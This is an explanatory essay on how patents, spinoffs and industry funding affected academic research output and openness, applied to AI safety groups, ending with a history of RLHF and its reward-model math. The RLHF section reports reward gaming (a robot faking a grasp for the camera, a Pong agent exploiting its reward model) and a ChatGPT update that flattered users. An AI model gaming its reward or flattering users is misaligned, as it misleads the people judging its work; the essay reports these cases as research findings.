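In *Commercializing the laboratory*, Fabrizio and Di Minin (2008) studied scientists from many more fields, including engineering, medicine and computer science. They compared 150 university inventors with 150 colleagues who had no patents. Each colleague came from the same department as an inventor and had earned a PhD at about the same time. From 1975 to 1995, the inventors published an average of 4.0 papers a year, and the others 2.2. Compared with their own past, inventors also published more as they patented more, but the link weakened as their patents accumulated. Citations per paper changed little after a first patent and fell among scientists who patented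 repeatedly. Either these scientists' later work mattered less to others, or the patents discouraged people from building on it.

Breschi, Lissoni and Montobbio (2008) studied a matched sample of 592 Italian academic inventors and controls. They also found that patenting raised output, but the benefit lasted longer for serial inventors. The findings may differ partly because of who counts as a serial inventor. Fabrizio and Di Minin's inventors averaged more than ten patents each, and five of them had at least 50, while most patenters in the random sample of life scientists had one or two. It may be that 50 patents harm a professor's publishing, while a few probably don't.

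Neither of these studies measured topics. Thursby and Thursby (2010), in *University Licensing*, came closer with records on 4,988 scientists and engineers at 11 American universities, mostly from 1983 to 1999. They looked at invention disclosures, which researchers file to tell their university about something it might license. A disclosure shows that the researcher is willing to commercialize, whether or not the invention is later patented or licensed. Nearly two-thirds of the researchers never disclosed an invention.

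Thursby and Thursby measured how basic the work was using an existing rating of journals, which treats a journal as basic if more applied journals cite it often but it seldom cites them. Only about a third of the papers were in rated journals. Researchers published the largest number of basic papers around the time of a disclosure, but basic papers made up a smaller share of their work than they did for people who never disclosed. For example, a researcher who went from six basic papers out of ten to seven out of 13 would have published more basic research, but its share of their work would have fallen from 60% to 54%.

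Disclosing may have changed what researchers worked on, or disclosers may always have been more applied. The data give some support to the second explanation. In ten of the years, the basic share differed significantly, at the 5% level, between disclosers around the time of a disclosure and people who never disclosed. It differed significantly between disclosers' active and inactive periods in only three years. If disclosing had changed people's work, the second comparison should have shown the change more clearly, although it could easily miss a change that lasted beyond the active period.

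Thursby and Thursby also built a mathematical model of a professor's career to predict how licensing income would affect research. The professor divides the time left after teaching between basic research, applied research and leisure, and cares about solving puzzles, reputation and money. They ran the model with and without licensing income under many assumptions. Licensing always lowered the ratio of basic to applied research, but in most runs it increased the amount of basic research, because the professor gave up leisure to do more of both. The amount of basic research fell only when the professor couldn't publish the applied research or when the licensing income was extremely high.

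### Founding a company

Starting a company takes far more of a scientist's time than getting a patent. In *Attention to Exploration*, Fini, Perkmann and Ross (2022) studied academics who founded companies while keeping their posts at Imperial College London. They used university records from 2001 to 2011 and the UK company register, and counted someone as a founder only if that person had been a director from the start and had significant control of the firm. Of the 6,653 academics in their analysis of topics, 143 were founders.

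They checked whether a scientist had published that year in a field new to them, according to a standard classification of journals. Using the same kind of weighting as the patent study, they found that founders had 29% higher odds of doing so. Non-founders published in a new field in about 21% of years, so the effect would raise a typical scientist's chance to about 26%. The effect was weaker for scientists who already worked with many colleagues from other departments, though this difference was only marginally significant.

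Fini and colleagues attribute the change to a shift in what founders pay attention to. A founder has to solve problems that don't fit inside one discipline, and meets engineers, customers and investors who know about other things. In one of their examples, a life scientist who studies the role of certain peptides in the body starts developing an obesity drug and has to learn how doctors treat diabetes. This is the most optimistic finding in the literature on research topics, since the company seems to broaden the founder's research.

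However, a scientist who publishes more papers has more chances to publish in a new field. If each paper has a 10% chance of being in a new field, a scientist who publishes two papers a year has a 19% chance of at least one such paper, and one who publishes three has a 27% chance. The analysis of topics adjusts for past exploration, outside collaborations and other factors, but not for the number of papers published that year. Some of the effect could therefore come from higher output instead of a change in direction.

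Founders' papers also collected an estimated 73 more citations over three years, but work in new fields accounted for only about five of those. The theory that founders do more important research because they explore new fields therefore explains very little of their lead. Most of it must come from something else, such as fame, money or talent.

Other studies of founders who stayed had mixed results. Fini and colleagues describe a study by Buenstorf of senior scientists at Germany's Max Planck Society. Licensing an invention to one's own company was associated with better research performance, but being involved in running a company was associated with worse performance. Lowe and Gonzalez-Brambila compared 150 American faculty founders with people from the same graduate schools and with the founders' coauthors. Engineering founders published more than both groups, while biomedical founders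 published more than people from their graduate schools but less than their coauthors.

In *Life Scientist Mobility from Academe to Industry*, Toole and Czarnitzki (2007) studied scientists who went to work for companies. They identified these scientists through a US program that gives research grants to small firms and requires the lead scientist to spend at least 51% of their time at the firm. Their sample had 89 scientists who had previously held university grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 444 randomly chosen NIH-funded peers.

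The scientists who later joined a firm had published 26% more papers a year than their peers. After joining, they published 16.7% fewer papers than before, or 0.37 fewer a year, and won less NIH money. The drop is probably larger for people who leave completely, because about a third of the 89 scientists left only for a while. About a third left for good, and Toole and Czarnitzki couldn't trace the rest. Some papers published after the move would also describe work done before it. According to a summary by SSTI, an American organization that follows innovation policy, a later study by the same economists found that scientists who returned to a university published more again, but only about as much as colleagues who had never left.

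Toole and Czarnitzki then estimated how many papers American universities were losing to spinoffs. They assumed that each spinoff permanently takes one scientist from a university, which immediately hires an average peer as a replacement. From 1994 to 2004, the lost papers would equal 86% of MIT's publications. They call the estimate speculative, and it is probably too high as a measure of lost public knowledge because it ignores what the scientists publish after they leave for companies. The published version, *Commercializing Science* (2010), still describes the movement of scientists into firms as a potential "brain drain".

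The scientists in all of these studies chose to commercialize, but Norway provides a rare case of a change they didn't choose. In 2003 it abolished the professor's privilege and gave universities most of the rights to their academics' inventions. Hvide and Jones, in *University Innovation and the Professor's Privilege* (2018), found that university researchers then started companies and filed patents at about half the previous rate. How much scientists commercialize evidently depends strongly on how much of an invention they own, but there is no estimate of how the reform affected the topics they studied.

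### Why leaving is different

Professors who patent still draw a university salary and are promoted mainly for their papers, so they have good reason to keep publishing. A good scientific reputation also helps them sell an invention, because companies find early research hard to judge and rely on the inventor's standing. The patent is also often a by-product of the research. In interviews with Agrawal and Henderson, which Fabrizio and Di Minin cite, MIT scientists said that they decided whether to patent after doing the research and didn't choose projects in order to patent. If so, that would help explain why their topics hardly changed.

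Company employees have much less reason to publish than academics do. Fini and colleagues therefore studied only people who stayed in full-time academic employment, since those who left would publish less simply because they had left.

Other studies dropped the leavers less deliberately. Fabrizio and Di Minin kept only the inventors they could confirm as faculty, which excluded people who were working in industry by the time of the check. The life-science study did follow scientists until they left, and found that filing a patent made leaving in the following year about 35% more likely, though the result was only marginally significant. It then used a second set of weights to estimate what would have happened if everyone had stayed. Removing departures makes sense in a study of professors, but departures are the outcome that matters most for safety groups.

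The positive and negative results are mostly compatible. Commercial work can make professors more productive by giving them money, equipment and new contacts, but it can also persuade some to leave, after which they publish less. A university that counts only the patenters who stay will overestimate the net benefit.

### What carries over to safety groups

The findings on patents are a poor guide to what happens to research output when a safety nonprofit such as Apollo Research becomes a company. The staff usually move into the company together, and no university department promotes them for publishing papers. Unlike the professors at MIT, they also decide what to sell before much of the research begins. The findings would apply to a professor who licenses a monitoring tool and keeps teaching.

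The Imperial College study's findings would apply to a professor who starts a safety company on the side. Contact with customers might well give them new research questions, which supports the hope that monitoring companies will come across realistic examples of misalignment. But work in any field new to the scientist counted as exploration in the study, so an interpretability researcher who started writing about sales forecasting would count too.

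The leavers in Toole and Czarnitzki's study are the closest match in employment, and their 16.7% drop is smaller than a pessimist might expect. But they were biomedical researchers working on government grants, which put less pressure on a firm than venture capital does. The study also didn't measure what they worked on, and none of these papers shows whether people who move fully into a company change topics.

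Thursby and Thursby's model may be more useful here than their data. In the model, licensing mostly leaves room for more basic research because professors can publish their applied work and have spare time to give up. A safety company may keep much of its applied work secret, and people at a small nonprofit may have little spare time. The model would then predict less basic research, but it describes professors and would need rebuilding before anyone relied on it for a company.

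The effect also depends on the size of the field. If 12% of life scientists patent and each of them moves 8.8% closer to patentable topics, the average for the whole field moves by only about 1%, and the other 88% can take up the topics that patenters leave. But in a specialty with three or four groups, a single group switching to patentable topics could end work on its old topic for years.

How much research a university loses when a scientist leaves for a company depends on whether it can hire a replacement. Toole and Czarnitzki estimated the loss at 0.54 papers a year for each scientist who leaves, assuming the university could hire an average NIH-funded scientist from a pool of about 61,000. If there is nobody to hire, the university loses the scientist's entire output, about 2.6 papers a year on their figures. Many of those papers might still be published, but a company would decide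 which ones. That is a particular problem for research that tests AI developers' claims, which is valuable partly because the people doing it don't depend on sales.

Computer scientists are closer to AI safety researchers than biologists are, but little of this evidence is about them. Computer science and electrical engineering together account for 11% of Fabrizio and Di Minin's sample, or about 33 people. Agrawal and Henderson studied 236 scientists in mechanical and electrical engineering at MIT and found that patenting had no effect on how much they published. Thursby and Thursby report that Goldfarb, Marschke and Smith found that electrical engineers at Stanford who disclosed inventions tended to publish more than those who didn't, and that their papers were about as good. These results don't suggest that patenting harms engineers more than it harms biologists. But they are about professors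 in the years before AI companies began competing for researchers, so they are weak evidence about people who can now leave for a developer with far more computing power than any university.

I expect that becoming a company would shift a safety group's topics more than patenting shifted professors' topics, because a whole company must feel more commercial pressure than a professor with one patent. But the small shift among professors isn't necessarily a minimum for safety groups. The professors started with nearly free choice of topic, while a safety nonprofit already has to propose work that a handful of funders will pay for. If those funders and the company's customers want similar things, as they might for monitoring and security, the conversion could change the group's topics very little.

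## What patents and industry money did to openness in universities

Professors who patented mostly kept publishing, but counting their papers doesn't show how late the papers came out, what they left out or whether anyone else could use the results. Suppose a company pays a university laboratory to develop a test for a disease. The laboratory might delay its paper by six months so the university can file a patent, or never publish the experiments in which the test failed. It might publish everything but refuse to send other scientists the cells they need to repeat the work. Or it might publish and share everything, after which the patent's owner stops other laboratories from using the test. These problems have different causes and different evidence, though people often call them all secrecy. The clearest harm to research came from data and materials that scientists couldn't get, while patents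 alone rarely stopped academics from doing anything.

### Delays

Companies that pay for university research usually want to see the results before publication. Campbell, Koski and Blumenthal (2004), in *The Triple Helix*, report that sponsors commonly get 30 to 90 days to review a paper before the researchers submit it, and some ask for longer. According to the National Academies' *Influence of Technology Transfer on University Research Norms and Practices*, half of the sponsors in a survey that Thursby and Thursby published in 2007 sought a clause delaying publication in 90% of their contracts. The average delay was four months, though some companies wanted a year.

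Patent law explains part of the delay in publication. In most countries, an inventor who publishes before filing can lose the right to a patent. The United States lets inventors file up to a year after publishing, and also lets them secure an early filing date with a quick provisional application. The National Academies think these rules have made delays less necessary for American universities, which used provisional applications for 75% of their filings in 2004. However, a provisional application protects an invention only if it contains enough detail to support the later claims, and a university with a small patent budget may not pay for that.

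Long delays were still fairly common in the 1990s. In 1997, David Blumenthal and colleagues reported that about 20% of the 2,167 life scientists they surveyed at American universities had delayed a publication by more than six months at least once in three years. Campbell and colleagues add that scientists with industry funding were significantly more likely than others to have delayed results that long for commercial reasons.

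These surveys count scientists rather than delayed papers, so a professor who delayed one paper out of 30 counts the same as one who delayed all 30. But industry-funded scientists also publish more. In another survey that Campbell and colleagues describe, scientists with industry money averaged 14.6 papers in three years, against 10.1 for those without it. If every paper had the same 2% chance of a long delay, 26% of the industry-funded scientists and 18% of the others would report at least one. Some of the measured difference could therefore exist even if industry money had no effect on whether a paper was delayed.

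### Results that never appear

In *Delay and secrecy*, Czarnitzki, Grimpe and Toole studied how often sponsors stop publication altogether rather than just delay it. They used a 2008 online survey in which German researchers with PhDs, working at universities and nonprofit institutes, reported whether outside funding, public or private, had ever led to a delay in publishing or a partial or complete ban. Of the 856 researchers with outside funding, 341 had received some from industry.

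Of those 341, half reported no restriction, 9% reported only a delay, and 41% reported a partial or complete ban. Among researchers whose outside funding came from other sources, 85% reported no restriction, 7% a delay, and 7% a ban. Industry funding was therefore associated with many more bans but only slightly more delays.

The averages that the economists published also make it possible to work out how many researchers in each field reported a ban.

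| Field | Some industry funding | Other outside funding only |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 60% | 31% |
| Natural sciences | 40% | 2% |
| Social sciences | 34% | 5% |
| Life sciences | 20% | 7% |

Some of these groups are small. The 31% for engineers, for example, is about 16 of 51 people, and some of them may have had money from defense agencies, which also restrict publication. But life scientists had the lowest rate of any industry-funded group, and most of the American evidence is about them, so it may understate what happens in engineering, which is closer to work on AI.

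Researchers who take industry money may differ from those who don't, so Czarnitzki and colleagues adjusted for field, employer, patents, publications and the size of the research budget. They also adjusted for who gets outside funding, which reduced their estimate of industry's influence by 18%. In the adjusted model, increasing industry's share of a researcher's outside budget by ten percentage points raises the chance of a delay or ban from 25.3% to 29.7%.

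It is still possible that researchers who don't mind secrecy are more likely to seek out companies. To rule this out, the economists needed something that pushes researchers towards industry but has no other connection with secrecy. They used gender and researchers' opinions of how transparent the European Union's grant referees were, reasoning that people who distrust the referees turn to companies. Industry's share of funding still predicted restrictions, but this check adds little because the two variables predicted industry funding only weakly (an F-statistic of 5.3, when economists usually want at least 10).

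The survey also didn't record how many papers the bans affected or how important they were. One confidential report in five years would count as a ban. When a researcher had both public and company money, the answers don't show which sponsor imposed the restriction.

Some research contracts let companies restrict what researchers publish. Czarnitzki and colleagues cite a study of American university-industry research centers, 53% of which let companies delay a publication and 35% of which let them delete information from it. In a French sample of 130 public laboratories, 55% allowed delays and 53% allowed suppression. A company may never use such a clause, but a researcher who knows about it may not bother to write the paper.

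The National Academies are much less worried, and found little evidence that protecting inventions had caused more than modest delays in publication. The conclusions differ partly because German contracts and patent law aren't the same as American ones, and partly because a study of late papers will miss results that never became papers. The National Academies acknowledge that scientists may leave crucial details out of their papers for commercial reasons, and that nobody has systematically studied how often this happens.

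### Data and materials

A published paper may be of little use to someone who can't get the data or materials behind it. Eric Campbell and colleagues surveyed 1,240 geneticists and 600 other life scientists at the 100 American universities with the most NIH funding. Among geneticists who had asked another academic for something related to a published finding, 47% had been refused at least once in three years, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Study examines data withholding in academic genetics* (2002). Refusals had left 28% of geneticists unable to confirm published research.

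Only 12% of geneticists said they had refused such a request themselves. In a 2003 survey of 1,077 doctoral students and postdoctoral fellows, *Data withholding and the next generation of scientists*, 23% had failed to get something related to published research, but only 8% had turned anyone down. These gaps may exist because a few scientists with popular materials refuse many people, or because scientists don't count emails they never answered as refusals. The count also depends on what people regard as withholding. According to *Codifying Collegiality*, a paper on data-sharing policy, 44% of geneticists and 32% of other life scientists had withheld data.

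Commercial motives account for some of this, but scientists more often want to protect their own or their students' papers. *Sharing in Science* (American Scientist, 2002) reports that about 30% of the geneticists surveyed had withheld unpublished results from other academics. Of these, 75% rated protecting their students' ability to publish as very important, 67% protecting their own, and 21% honoring an agreement with a sponsor.

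Secrecy also varied with the type of tie to industry. Among geneticists with no ties, 12% usually or always held back unpublished information at conferences, compared with 15% of those whose ties were limited to research funding and 19% of those who could gain personally, for instance by owning shares or consulting. HealthDay's *Secrecy Becoming Common in Scientific Research* describes a later analysis in which scientists who withheld data were more likely to have ties to industry beyond research funding. The founder of a company might therefore be a bigger risk to openness than a professor with a corporate grant.

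Competition may also be part of the reason. In the American Scientist article, 40% of the geneticists with something to gain said that someone had beaten them to a result after they shared it, compared with 28% of those without ties. If commercially attractive topics are also the most competitive, those geneticists would have had more reason to be careful even without money at stake. After adjusting for some differences, including how much a scientist published, Blumenthal's 1997 survey found that scientists who commercialized their research had 2.45 times the odds of refusing to share results. If 6% of other scientists refused, that would mean about 13.5% of those who commercialized. The odds were raised by about as much (2.09 times) for scientists working on something similar to the Human Genome Project, the public effort to sequence human DNA.

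Scientists also have reasons to share early. *Prepublication Disclosure of Scientific Results* (Thursby and Jiang, 2018) surveyed 7,103 researchers in nine fields. In seven of the fields, most scientists disclosed results before publication to get feedback, gain credit and attract collaborators, although some withheld crucial results when they presented their work. A company that wants feedback on a monitoring tool might similarly describe at a conference what the tool does but leave out the part a competitor would need.

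Research materials may have become harder to get over time. The National Academies compare two surveys in which academics turned down 10% of requests for materials in 1997–1999 and 18% in 2003–2004. Refusals were more common when a request went to or came from a company. Academics mostly cited the effort involved or the need to protect their publications, while companies mostly wanted to protect commercial value. Of the formal agreements that scientists negotiated to get materials, 11% took more than a month. Of the problems they reviewed, the National Academies thought only access to materials needed action.

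### Why patents seldom stop academics

Heller and Eisenberg argued that if many owners held patents on the early steps of biomedical research, later researchers might need so many permissions that they would give up. This is known as the anti-commons hypothesis.

In 2004–2005, Walsh, Cho and Cohen surveyed about 2,000 randomly selected biomedical scientists to test whether patents obstructed research. According to the National Academies, none of them had abandoned a line of research because of someone else's patent, and patents very rarely caused a significant delay or a change of direction. Patents did little harm mainly because most scientists didn't know whether their methods were patented and didn't try to find out. Patent owners also seldom sue universities. That could change if owners enforced their patents more aggressively.

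Mildred Cho and colleagues interviewed 122 directors of clinical laboratories, and 65% of them had heard from a patent or license holder about a possible infringement. Thirty laboratories had stopped offering at least one genetic test, including about a quarter of the university laboratories. Patent owners can easily find out which laboratories offer a test, and they have a reason to object because each test is a possible lost sale. They have much more difficulty discovering that a postdoctoral fellow has used a patented technique for one experiment.

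### What happens when the patent arrives

Murray and Stern looked for an effect of patents on citations using patent-paper pairs, in which scientists disclose one discovery in both a paper and a patent. Papers in these pairs get more citations than other papers, but this is weak evidence about the effect of patents, because scientists are more likely to patent a discovery that looks important.

Murray and Stern avoided this problem by using the delay between publication and patent grant. A paper usually comes out well before the patent office grants the patent, so for a time other scientists can read about the discovery while nobody has an enforceable right to it. The grant creates an owner who can object, but it doesn't change the discovery or the paper. A change in citations at that point should therefore reflect the legal right and not the quality of the work.

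Citations also rise and fall with a paper's age, so the method needs similar papers without patents for comparison. If, for example, citations to those papers fall by 20% as they age, from 10 a year to 8, then citations to a paper from a patent-paper pair should fall by 20% too, from 15 a year before the grant to 12 after it. If they fall to 10.2, the estimated effect of the patent is a 15% reduction from the expected 12.

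In the real data, the shortfall was about 10–20%. The National Academies call this evidence of a "modest" anti-commons effect, and note that Murray and Stern avoided drawing a causal conclusion. The pair also found no significant effect for patents on research tools, where the theory predicts the most trouble.

If scientists don't know about patents, it is odd that citations fall. Some of the missing citations may be ones that would have come from companies, which can check who owns what more easily than universities can. Scientists may also have kept using the discovery but stopped citing it. Gans, Murray and Stern (2013) suggest in *Contracting Over the Disclosure of Scientific Knowledge* that researchers may leave out a citation to look less like a target for a lawsuit. In that case, the fall in citations would overstate the loss to research.

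### Celera, gene patents and mice

Two studies of human genes seem to contradict each other. In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), Heidi Williams studied Celera, a company that raced the public Human Genome Project to sequence human DNA. Celera's contracts let academics look at its sequences but not pass them on, and companies had to negotiate a license to use them commercially. The protection on each gene ended when the public project sequenced it too, which took two years at most. Williams compared these genes with others that had been public from the start and found that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by about 20–30%. The gap persisted after the genes became public.

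Sampat and Williams then studied gene patents in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (2019). They found that patented genes had already looked more valuable before anyone patented them, so simply comparing them with other genes would be misleading. Instead, they compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in unsuccessful ones. They also used the fact that some patent examiners are stricter than others, which makes the outcome partly a matter of luck. With both methods, they found that gene patents had, on average, no important effect on later research or products.

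The most likely explanation is that Celera controlled access to the data and the patent owners didn't. Patent applications make a gene's sequence public whether or not the patent office approves them, so anyone could read about the genes in both of Sampat and Williams's groups. Their study measures the effect of the right to exclude others once the information is public, and academics mostly ignore that right. A scientist can't ignore a contract in the same way, because they have to accept it to get the data. Celera's customers also had to negotiate before they knew what a gene was useful for, which might have been enough to make them work on a different gene.

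A third study, *Of Mice and Academics* by Murray and colleagues, examined what happened when a company relaxed its patent terms. DuPont controlled the patents on certain genetically engineered mice, and in the late 1990s it reached agreements with the NIH to make the mice easier for academics to use and share. The study compared later research on those mice with research on engineered mice that the agreements didn't cover. According to Czarnitzki and colleagues' summary, better access led to more research that built directly on the earlier work and to a wider variety of experiments.

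So openness can affect the direction of research as well as its amount. A scientist who has to negotiate for a mouse will probably do so for an experiment that is likely to work, but may not bother for a speculative one. But the agreements changed both the legal terms and the ease of getting a mouse, so the study can't separate their effects. Few academics worry about patents, so access to the mice may well have mattered more than the legal terms.

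### Bargaining over what to publish

Gans and colleagues point out that companies publish a lot in the pharmaceutical industry, where patents are strong. Merck's scientists published more than 10,000 papers from 1985 to 1997, while Intel's published 665. This pattern runs against the usual worry about commercial science, that stronger patents mean fewer papers. To explain it, the economists built a mathematical model in which a scientist and a company bargain over what to disclose.

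A scientist and a company can keep a discovery secret, publish it, patent it, or both publish and patent it. The scientist wants money and recognition, and the company wants profit. They choose the option with the greatest combined benefit, then divide the gain through the scientist's salary. A scientist who gets to publish accepts lower pay, which fits earlier evidence on scientists' wages.

The company mainly worries that a competitor will learn enough to enter the market. In an invented case, a competitor would cost the company $1 million, and the scientist values publication at $100,000. The net cost of each choice is the expected loss to competition minus the value of publishing.

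| Choice | Chance of a competitor, strong patents | Net cost | Chance of a competitor, weak patents | Net cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 20% | $200,000 | 20% | $200,000 |
| Paper only | 50% | $400,000 | 50% | $400,000 |
| Patent only | 15% | $150,000 | 30% | $300,000 |
| Patent and paper | 20% | $100,000 | 45% | $350,000 |

When patents are strong, the cheapest choice is to patent and publish, because the patent blocks most imitators and the paper adds only $50,000 to the expected loss. If patents are weakened, secrecy becomes the cheapest choice, because a patent would do more to inform competitors than to stop them, so the paper is not published.

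The opposite can happen if the company hopes to sell licenses to later researchers. Suppose patents are strong and a license would bring in $120,000 if the company doesn't publish, but only $40,000 if it does, because later researchers could learn much of what they need from the paper. Patenting without publishing then costs a net $30,000, and doing both costs a net $60,000, so the company withholds the paper.

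In the full model, taking out a patent never reduces publication if, at every level of disclosure d,

[F₀′(d) − F₁′(d)] × Δ ≥ (δ/3) × (1 − γ) × |k′(d)|

The left side is the protection that a patent gives to a company that publishes. In it, F₀′ and F₁′ are how fast the chance of competition rises as disclosure increases, without and with a patent respectively, and Δ is what a competitor would cost the company. The right side is the licensing income that publishing puts at risk. In it, k′ is how fast disclosure lowers later researchers' costs, γ is the probability that the patent blocks later researchers who have no license, and δ is how much the company values future income. The 3 reflects the three parties that share the savings from a license. If the patent is certain to block unlicensed research, γ is 1 and the right side is zero.

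In the model, the same costs and profits can also lead to either an open industry or a secretive one. Part of a scientist's reward for publishing is citations, which come only if later scientists publish too. If everyone expects secrecy, publishing is less rewarding, so secrecy continues.

The evidence for the model is thin. After patent officials tightened the rules on gene patents around 2000, Human Genome Sciences went from publishing 52 papers in 1999 to fewer than 40 a year in 2001–2004. Gans and colleagues see this as a sign that weaker patents reduced publication. But the company also filed more patents than before, which is odd if patents had become less useful, and a single company might have published less for other reasons. IBM's history fits what the model says about licensing. IBM began encouraging patents in 1989 and came to rely more on license fees, and its inventors published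 less in the 1990s, but the study that reported this also didn't establish cause.

### When a patent offers little protection

Many AI training methods are hard to patent usefully. A competitor can use one inside its own data centers, and the finished AI model may show no sign of it, so the owner would struggle to prove infringement. A patent would also disclose the method to potential copiers. In the model by Gans and colleagues, such a company has little reason to file a patent, and if it doesn't publish a paper, it will probably keep the method secret. Applying this to AI companies is an inference, since Gans and colleagues didn't model them specifically and the surveys of scientists didn't cover them.

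The inference is weaker for software that customers can see. Microsoft researchers have both patented and published an image-processing method, and a company that sells a monitoring tool might do the same. Secrecy is also less attractive if employees will soon take the method to a competitor, or if researchers care enough about publishing. In the invented case, with no patent available, the scientist would have to value publication at more than $300,000 for it to be a better choice than secrecy. Researchers whom several companies want to hire might be able to insist on publishing.

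How much a company loses by publishing a safety technique also depends on what the technique does. If it makes a model slower or more expensive, the company loses little when competitors copy it, and may even prefer that they do. If it also makes the product better, publishing it gives away an advantage over competitors. Companies therefore have the most reason to keep secret the methods with a negative alignment tax, which competitors would be happiest to adopt.

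Outsiders would also find that kind of secrecy harder to undo than a patent. The NIH could negotiate over DuPont's mice because everyone knew the mice existed and who controlled them. A funder that wanted a company to release an unpublished training method would first have to learn that the method existed.

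## How RLHF went from alignment method to product training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known safety method that also makes a product better. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version in 2017 as a contribution to safety, although a company might be expected to keep such a method secret. In 2022 OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT. In 2025 the company withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users. The flattery came partly from the use of users' approval ratings in training.

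### A goal nobody could write down

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, and a reward function scores its attempts. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that nobody knows how to write that function for many tasks, such as getting a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg. A programmer can write a rough substitute, but the robot may then score well on it without doing what the programmer wanted. This difficulty was behind some of the worry about more powerful AI. But people can recognize a clean table, so the researchers had people judge the program's attempts.

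A contractor watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better clip in each pair. Software fitted a reward model to these choices, and the program being trained then practiced against that model, mostly without a human watching. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took less than an hour of a person's time, while the robot practiced for about 70 hours. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand, and the resulting backflip was less elegant.

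The method already had a weakness that would matter later. One robot was supposed to grasp an object, but learned to put its hand between the object and the camera so it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers fixed this by adding lines to the picture to help people judge depth. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) described another failure, which occurred when people stopped giving feedback early in training. The reward model then had to predict rewards for situations that nobody had judged, and a program playing Pong learned to hit the ball back and forth forever instead of trying to win.

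Christiano wanted RLHF to be a first step toward supervising AI systems whose work people can't judge. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he recalls that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgments, so they had little interest in this harder problem. His preferred solutions, such as having AI systems help the human judges, needed the same machinery as RLHF. He hoped that showing RLHF worked would let researchers move on to the harder problem.

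### From one comparison to a trained model

OpenAI later applied RLHF to language models in three steps, which *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes in detail. First, paid labelers write good answers to a set of prompts, and the company trains an existing model to imitate those answers. The model then writes several answers to each of many other prompts, labelers rank them, and the company trains a reward model to predict the rankings. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that the reward model scores its answers higher.

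The reward model gives each answer a score, r. It predicts that a labeler will prefer answer A to answer B with probability

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The probability that a labeler will prefer one response to the other depends only on the gap between their two scores, much as a chess player's chance of winning depends on the gap between the players' ratings. The loss for one comparison is −log P, where P is the probability the reward model assigned to the labeler's actual choice, and training minimizes the average loss.

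Suppose someone asks whether a business plan is sound. Answer A points out a hole in the budget, and answer B praises the plan. The reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4, so it predicts a 69% chance that a labeler will prefer A. The loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37, if the labeler picks A, and −ln 0.31, or 1.17, if the labeler picks B.

A surprising choice also moves the scores further than an expected one. With a step size of 0.5, a vote for A raises A's score by 0.155 and lowers B's by the same amount, so the prediction rises from 69% to 75%. A vote for B instead lowers A's score and raises B's by 0.345 each, and the prediction falls to 53%. In practice, training adjusts the scores indirectly by changing the network's weights, so a vote about one business plan also affects how the reward model scores answers to other questions.

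The language model's training then maximizes

average of [r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))] + γ × average of log π(z)

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer, π(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained gives that answer, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability before reinforcement learning began. The term with β penalizes the model for drifting away from the starting model. Without it, the language model could learn to give strange answers that the reward model happens to score highly, much as the robot learned to fool the camera. In the last term, z is a piece of the ordinary text that the model originally learned from, and γ sets how much the training rewards the model for still predicting such text well.

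The effect of β is easier to see if γ is zero, A and B are the only possible answers, and the starting model gives them equally often. Training then raises the objective by shifting probability towards A until the quantity in square brackets is the same for both answers. At that point, the log of π(A)/π(B) equals the score gap divided by β. With a gap of 0.8 and β = 1, the trained model gives answer A 69% of the time, the same as the reward model's predicted probability that a labeler prefers A. With β = 0.2, it gives answer A 98% of the time.

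RLHF can turn a moderate preference into near-uniform behavior. This is useful if people prefer honest criticism, but RLHF amplifies bad preferences just as effectively. If 55% of people would rather hear praise, praise scores 0.2 higher, and at β = 0.2 the model gives praise 73% of the time.

### A small model that people preferred to a large one

Ouyang and colleagues built InstructGPT from GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model at the time. They used about 13,000 prompts for the written demonstrations, 33,000 for the rankings and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Most prompts came from customers who had tried an earlier version in the Playground, a web page for experimenting with OpenAI's models. A labeler ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which gave six to 36 comparisons.

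About 40 contractors did the labeling. OpenAI found them through Upwork and Scale AI and chose those who did well on a screening test that checked, among other things, whether they could spot harmful text. Most were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. OpenAI's researchers wrote the labeling instructions and answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room, so their own preferences also shaped the results.

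The labelers preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. Giving GPT-3 a carefully written prompt with examples reduced this share to 71%. On tasks where the answer should have used only information from a text the customer supplied, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%.

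The labelers were judging answers to the kinds of request that OpenAI's customers made, and GPT-3 often failed to recognize these as requests, so the result doesn't mean that the small model knew more than the large one. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike of OpenAI gave the example of asking GPT-3 to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. It might go on to explain gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, as if it were continuing a web page. Labelers who had supplied none of the training data also preferred InstructGPT, and the preference held for prompts that customers had written for GPT-3.

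The safety results were mixed. When a prompt asked for respectful language, InstructGPT produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when a prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT produced much more of it than GPT-3 did. InstructGPT was also no less biased than GPT-3. RLHF had made the model better at following instructions, which makes a model safer only if the person giving them wants something safe.

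Plain RLHF also imposed a measurable alignment tax, making InstructGPT worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Adding the γ term recovered much of the loss and took the model past GPT-3 on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose sensible endings to short passages. The model still lagged on translation and two reading tests, but few of OpenAI's customers wanted anything like those tests. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of their use, while brainstorming and open-ended writing made up about 57%, so for most customers the alignment training made the model more useful overall.

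### Why it sold

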